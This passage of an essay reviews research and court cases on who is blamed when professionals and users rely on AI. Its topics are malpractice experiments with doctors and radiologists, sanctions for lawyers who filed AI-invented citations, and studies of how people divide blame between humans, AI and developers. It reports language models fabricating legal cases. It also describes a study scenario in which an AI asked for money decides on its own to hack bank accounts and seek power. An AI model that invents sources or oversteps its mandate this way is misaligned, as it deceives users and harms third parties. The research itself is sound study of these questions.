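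If courts apply the law as Price and colleagues describe it, doctors have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Gerke, one of those colleagues, told Medical Economics (2025) that this was still the safest way to use it. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients, and that this dose would fail in 20 of them while the standard dose would fail in 30. A doctor who follows the AI may face 20 patients with strong claims. If she ignores it, 30 treatments will fail, but probably none will lead to a successful claim against her. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would therefore ignore the AI, and 10 more patients would suffer a failed treatment.

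### How mock jurors judge treatment decisions

Jurors may not judge doctors in this way. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered only 1,356 of them, mainly because many of the others failed comprehension checks.

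Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts don't use lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

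| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave standard dose, as AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave standard dose, against AI advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave unusual dose, as AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave unusual dose, against AI advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

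In the 2020 experiment, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points, although by Price and colleagues' analysis nothing else should have mattered. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice got a better rating than one who gave the standard dose against its advice.

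The order of the American ratings was the same in the later experiment, which Tacconelli and colleagues count as a successful replication. But following the AI now made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Americans may have become less impressed by AI. The later study also worded its question differently and asked people to imagine being jurors in a malpractice case, so the sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

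The German doctors were the most lenient, and their ratings for following the AI were similarly high for both doses. But they all came from four university hospitals and may not resemble court-appointed experts.

These ratings differ from jury verdicts because the participants heard no opposing experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers' guesses about what a jury would decide affect the settlement. Because every doctor in the story had AI advice, the experiments can't show whether following it protects a doctor or overriding it counts against her.

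### Radiologists who miss what an AI finds

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results of an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues (2025). In the experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story, including one with no AI, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

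| Version of the story | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the bleed, people sided with the patient about as often as when the radiologist had no AI, and the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI found the bleed, the share siding with the patient was almost 17 points higher than with no AI. This suggests that overriding an AI counts against a doctor more than agreeing with it protects her. In the case of the missed tumour, jurors might treat the radiologist much as they would if the clinic had no AI, though they could be harsher if they learned that she had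 accepted its answer at once.

Telling people about the AI's errors helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. Bernstein's explanation, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people often think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect".

The error rates could mislead jurors too. If only one patient in 100 has a bleed, a useless system that clears every scan will also be wrong in just 1% of its "clear" results. So the 1% figure doesn't show that the AI is good at finding bleeds, or that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. And if half the AI's alarms are false, the other half are real, so a radiologist has good reason to look again at any scan it flags.

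*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports a follow-up experiment. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who overrode an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's answer already in view, and 52.9% when she had read it alone first and again after seeing the AI's answer.

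The double reading may have convinced people that the radiologist had formed her own opinion and then reconsidered it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI, but that explanation fits poorly when the radiologist overruled it.

Bernstein and colleagues also expect double reading to make diagnoses more accurate, but this experiment didn't test that. People who answer first tend to resist even good advice, so a clinic that adopts double reading to protect its radiologists in court could find that they override correct warnings more often.

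Without such protection, the safest course for a radiologist may be to agree with every alarm. If half the alarms are false, half the patients she sends for more tests as a result will be healthy. Price and colleagues described the opposite incentive, which is to ignore the AI and keep to standard care. A doctor who has heard about both the law and the experiments may reasonably be unsure whether agreeing with the AI or ignoring it would protect her.

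Tacconelli and colleagues say there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may be a factor. The article advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice other than the fact that the system gave it.

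### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have much more experience with lawyers who rely on AI. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, with plausible names and page numbers, and lawyers have copied them into court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which someone had relied on such material. It had an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The database is incomplete because it depends partly on contributions from the public, and it also includes people who represented themselves.

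One of the harshest rulings came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of the defence lawyer's briefs didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court asked him to explain, he filed a reply containing another false citation. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against his client. In October she ordered him to personally pay another lawyer $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She said she objected only to his refusal to verify what the AI produced, not to lawyers using AI.

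Most penalties are smaller. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after a clerk found invented quotations in his first draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In Canada, a lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations had to pay $31,150 in costs. In *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), an expert told Law Times that no court or tribunal in the country had set a higher figure.

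Courts have little sympathy for lawyers who say they were busy, but a lack of time can affect the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing invented citations. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, took responsibility for the errors even though he had received the document at the last minute. The lack of time didn't excuse his breach of duty, although it may have helped to spare him a fine.

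### What carries over to medicine

A lawyer who signs a document vouches that she has made reasonable inquiries into what it says, so her duty is personal. The same is true of a radiologist, who signs her reports. But courts can punish the lawyers who appear before them without deciding whether the AI's developer was also at fault. Specialised legal research tools invent material too, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A developer that advertised such a tool as free of errors could deserve considerable blame, but the lawyer would still have had to check the tool's output.

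An hour of checking catches a larger share of the errors for the lawyer in *Flycatcher* than for the radiologist. If it takes a minute to look up each citation, the lawyer could have checked all 60 in an hour and found all 14 fakes. In an hour of full checks, the radiologist reads 60 scans, prevents an average of 3.6 errors and still makes 2.4. In another New York case, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge could reject a lawyer's claim that she had checked her citations by hand, because any such check would have exposed the fakes at once. A missed tumour doesn't show that the radiologist didn't look, because some errors remain even after a full check.

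But some checks in medicine are as easy as looking up a case. A doctor can compare a recommended dose with the usual one in seconds, or search for a study a chatbot cited. If she gives a patient five times the usual dose because she never looked it up, she has almost no excuse, much like the lawyers.

Lawyers also usually have more control over their time. They can start earlier, ask the court for an extension or turn down a client. A trauma doctor can't postpone treating an injured child, and the radiologist can't change the clinic's schedule by herself. Her situation is most like that of the local lawyer in Delaware, although she receives 180 scans an hour and he received one late document.

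A radiologist who doubts the AI's answer still has to report the scan as clear or suspicious, and the patient may suffer if the report is wrong. A lawyer who doubts a citation from an AI, by contrast, can leave it out, usually with little harm to the client.

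## How people assign blame between humans and AI

If the radiologist's patient sues, a jury may have to decide who was at fault, and the clinic's managers will probably have formed their own view by then. Psychologists study such judgements by giving people a short story about an accident and asking how responsible each party was. These judgements affect who pays and who loses a job, but the radiologist may not deserve blame even if most people would blame her.

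### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a primary and a secondary driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

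Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, whether the situation was harder for a human or for a machine. This seems to contradict what Awad and colleagues found, but Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that whether the human or the machine gets more blame depends on the comparison. Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine that had both contributed to the same crash, while Franklin and colleagues compared a car that drove itself with a different car that a person drove.

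The same people could therefore show both results. They might judge an AI that misses a tumour more harshly than a radiologist who misses one when each works alone, but still blame the radiologist more when she and the AI miss the same tumour.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will react too weakly to faulty automation in cars with shared control, and suggest that federal safety laws may work better than lawsuits. The jury in *Benavides* put two thirds of the fault on the driver, but it also reacted strongly against Tesla, ordering the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

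### A warning system that shares the credit

People may hold an AI system responsible even if it only gives a warning. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver with an AI assistant. The assistant was either inactive or warned the driver, in words or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver crashed in the version read by 388 people and avoided the crash in the version read by the other 358. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

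| Average rating | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the driver's rating when the assistant was active | −28 | −43 |
| Change in the assistant's rating when it was active | +47 | +137 |
| Active assistant's rating minus the driver's | −68 | +14 |

The 14-point difference in the last row was not significant in the main analysis, so people gave the driver and the assistant about equal credit for avoiding the crash. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

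After a crash, responsibility was "shared" only in a weak sense. The highest possible rating was 100, and the inactive assistant's rating was 143 points below the driver's, so it was at most −43. The active assistant's rating was 47 points higher, so it was at most 4, which is close to neither agreeing nor disagreeing. On average, then, people didn't really think the active assistant was responsible for the crash, but they rejected the idea less firmly than when it was inactive.

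Longin and colleagues were surprised that people gave the assistant more credit than blame, but this may be partly sensible. If an assistant gives a good warning and the driver crashes anyway, there is little to blame the assistant for.

The participants also mostly described the assistant as a tool, which we don't usually hold responsible for anything. In a follow-up study, 194 people judged a crash involving a warning system without AI, and the system's responsibility rating didn't rise when it was active. This suggests that the AI label matters. The evidence that the label affects the driver's rating is weaker, because that rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active, compared with 28 points for the AI. The 17-point drop wasn't statistically significant, but the follow-up had only half as many participants as the crash version of the main study.

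### The same act by a person and by an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story about a crime. In one version, Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In another, Brown explicitly orders it to hack the bank. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. About 160 people read the original stories and another 160 read the swapped ones. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

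| Role in the story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out that order | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack and does it | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people saw a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role, and blamed the human more. Within a single story, however, the AI could get more blame than the human. When Brown asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, people rated the AI's blame at 74 and Brown's at 50.

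Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as more autonomous. A man can refuse when an AI orders him to rob a bank, but people may assume that an AI has to do what its user tells it. If so, the higher ratings for humans reflect a real difference in control, not just prejudice against people. The swapped stories are also rather strange, because the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign.

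In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no such difference between humans and machines. Their three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which each party either followed or broke a norm. People put more blame on a party that broke a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. The type of wrongdoing may explain the disagreement. People may doubt that an AI has the intent that bank robbery requires, but it is easier to think of a machine as breaking a traffic rule.

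One version of the bank story shows that people can blame someone much more than he deserves. Brown tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising money for a campaign, but doesn't ask it for anything. The AI then decides to seek power and rob the bank. It is hard to see what Brown did wrong, yet participants gave him 49 out of 100 for blame, almost exactly what they gave him when he asked for money.

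### Adding a developer to the story

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado told 160 people about the AI's developer as well. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to test the system's security properly. People rated the developer 82 for causing the loss, the AI 73 and Brown 38. Without a developer in the story, Brown had scored 51 and the AI 80. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduces the user's causal role but not the AI's.

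That conclusion applies only when Brown's request was vague. When he ordered the hacking, his rating as a cause didn't fall significantly. Even with the vague request, his rating fell by 13 points and the AI's by 6, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The stories also differed in that only the version without a developer mentioned Brown's wish to fund his political campaign. The researchers' first study, with 50 people, left out both the campaign and the developer, and Brown scored 42 there. His score was only 4 points lower in the story with the developer. But that story also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people blame a user less when they hear about a careless developer, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

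Dividing the AI into parts produced a stranger result. In another study with 160 people, the story said that a language model had planned the hacking and a separate "agentic tool" had carried it out. When Brown's request was vague, his causal rating was only 25, well below both 51 and 42, even though the story added no new person and nothing new that excused him. A company could apparently change how much people blame its customers by describing its product as two components.

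Meier and colleagues also found that when people blamed one party more, they tended to blame the other less. This conflicts with the argument that two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. A jury that hears at length about the clinic's 20-second schedule may therefore blame the radiologist too little if she had plenty of time for this scan.

### Blame for people who had little control

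People also blame users who could hardly have prevented the harm. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment in which participants rated how responsible a driver, her car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and whether she could have taken control successfully. They put most of the responsibility on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash. This is close to a moral crumple zone, except that the participants knew about the driver's reduced control and mostly disregarded it.

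People can assign some of the blame for an accident to someone who had no driving to do. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people on accidents that injured a pedestrian. The experiments compared how much responsibility people assigned to the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the vehicle, but people held the first two more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The pattern appeared in both China and South Korea, and even when the person being judged wasn't in the car.

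In an ordinary taxi, people can blame the human driver. When a car has no human driver, some of the responsibility seems to shift to the nearest person. This may make sense for an owner, who chose to buy the car and may have to maintain it, but it makes much less sense for a taxi passenger, who only booked a ride.

People also assign more blame to someone who has the title of supervisor. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one. They judged everyone else associated with the AI less responsible and less deserving of punishment when it was supervised. This is reasonable if the supervisor is able to supervise. But if a clinic asks a radiologist to oversee the AI without giving her time for it, people may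 blame her more and the clinic less, although she has no more control than before.

### How responsible users feel

Users don't always judge themselves as other people would. Douer and Meyer tested this in the laboratory with pairs of people. One person made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other watched. The experiment used two systems, one more capable than the other.

The people making the decisions and those watching them agreed fairly well about how good the system was and how much the human contributed. But the decision-makers tended to explain bad outcomes by the system's limits more than by their own, and the observers gave too little weight to the system's ability when they judged the user's responsibility. An observer may therefore blame a user for following a system she was right to trust, as the managers in the cheese factory did. It would be sensible for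 the clinic to include someone who has read scans at 180 an hour in any inquiry into the missed tumour.

Faas and colleagues examined whether people feel less responsible when a system limits their choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone in flight. When the drone ran into trouble, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the possible actions available, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. In the first nine videos the available actions always included the right one, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

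People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so having two options was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. If participants were thinking only of the last crash, which they could not have prevented by choosing differently, then having a choice was enough to make them feel responsible for it.

Another possible explanation is that people with more than one option felt more responsible partly because they were responsible for more crashes. In the first nine trials, people with one option made better decisions because the AI had removed the wrong answers. The others crashed more often through their own mistakes, and may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered.

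Faas and colleagues give an inconsistent account of whether the number of options also changed how people judged the AI. Their abstract reports no change in judgements of the AI or its developer. Their results support this for the developer, but for the AI they report a significant overall effect (H = 11.35, p < .01) and a significant difference between people with one option and people with six (p < .02). H is the result of a test that ranks everyone's answers and compares the groups. They write that judgements of the AI "varied more" with one option, but don't say whether people held it more or less responsible. So it would be wrong to cite the experiment as showing that views of the AI stayed the same, or that responsibility moved from the user to the AI. The effect on how people judged themselves was much clearer (H = 98.87).

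Sharing a decision with a machine may affect people much as sharing it with a person does. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a game in which two players jointly decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Players who decided with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as those who decided with another human. *Check the box!* describes diffusion of responsibility, a general tendency for people to feel less responsible when they share a task with colleagues or an automated system. The officers in Salatino and colleagues' drone study also felt slightly less responsible with an AI than without one, but the study did not compare the AI with a human adviser.

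Feeling responsible doesn't necessarily make people act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which drivers generally said they accepted responsibility. But the more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over, and their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to stay aware. The feeling is also a poor guide to blame. A radiologist may feel guilty about missing a tumour that nobody could have found in 20 seconds, while a colleague who was doing a crossword feels no guilt.

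### When jurors can't blame the AI

Nguyen and colleagues tested what jurors do when they want to blame an AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories, which produced 398 records. In one story, criminals clone a woman's voice to fake her kidnapping. In the other three, an AI system gives someone a harmful weight-loss plan, leaks an unpublished manuscript or deletes business data.

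The jurors began by dividing the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did this more often in the two stories in which the deployer had helped cause the harm, so some of the blame given to the AI may have been meant for the company behind it. Those who blamed the AI were hardly more likely than the rest to think that AI systems can plan or feel pain.

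The researchers then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. Three jurors had given identical answers for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| Juror's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim gets from a $100,000 loss | If the user can't pay |
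|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The dollar figures are based on the assumptions that the victim's fault reduces the damages and that each defendant pays only its own share. All three jurors had originally agreed about everyone's fault, but the victim would receive $15,000 less under the last juror's verdict than under the first juror's, or $25,000 less if the user had no money.

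How often blame moves to the victim or user depends on what we think should happen to the AI's share. If the deployer should take all of it, as an employer takes on an employee's fault, blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23 of these, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. If everyone's share should simply rise in proportion, the juror in the second row did nothing unusual, and only 26 of 95 records (27%) count. (Proportions don't work for the two records that gave the AI all the fault.)

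The 73% figure depends on a moral view that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but don't fully endorse. The 27% figure is closer to what American courts usually do when one party can't pay its share. Most jurors didn't blame the AI to begin with, so blame shifted in about 18% of all usable records by the stricter standard and about 7% by the other.

The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. People often change their answers when asked the same question again, so some of the shift may not be due to removing the AI.

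### Consequences for verdicts

Real verdict forms don't list the AI system, so they don't show how much fault a jury would have given it. If some jurors blame the AI anyway, they may add part of that blame to the percentages for the user and the victim. A judge could make this less likely by telling jurors before they start whether the law treats the AI's errors as the deployer's own.

Nguyen and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. With the percentages in the table's last row, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the deployer even if the user had no money. But the victim would still lose the $15,000 because of the extra blame placed on them. In about a quarter of the records in which the AI was blamed, blame shifted only to the victim, so this remedy wouldn't help at all.

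One objection to the proposal is that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned about rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to the payment if it crosses a threshold. Only 10 of their 258 answers (3.9%) crossed that threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who hadn't heard of those rules. After accounting for jurors' initial answers, the researchers estimate that knowing the rules made an answer on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

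A few of the jurors who crossed the 50% cutoff moved just far enough to do so. One had put the victim's fault at 50%, which would have barred any payment, then lowered it to 49% and kept the same reasons. On a $100,000 loss, that change would give the victim $51,000 instead of nothing.

### What short stories leave out

Unlike real jurors, these mock jurors did not discuss the case before deciding. In about one record in four, the juror blamed the AI, so a jury of twelve might contain three people who want to. The experiment can't show whether those three would persuade the others or drop the idea.

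A short story also states as fact what a trial might take days to decide. In Carro and Lagnado's version with the vague request, readers are told that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to rob the bank. In court, the developer's lawyers would probably dispute both claims, and experts would argue about whether better testing could have found the problem. Most participants were members of the public, and few of them know how long it takes to read a scan, though they may judge a car crash from experience.

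Which parties a study asks about may matter most. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they asked about the overseer, the AI and the developer but not the organisation that deployed the system. The story of the missed tumour could likewise include only a radiologist, an AI and a developer. Readers could then divide the blame carefully without considering the clinic that allowed 20 seconds per scan.
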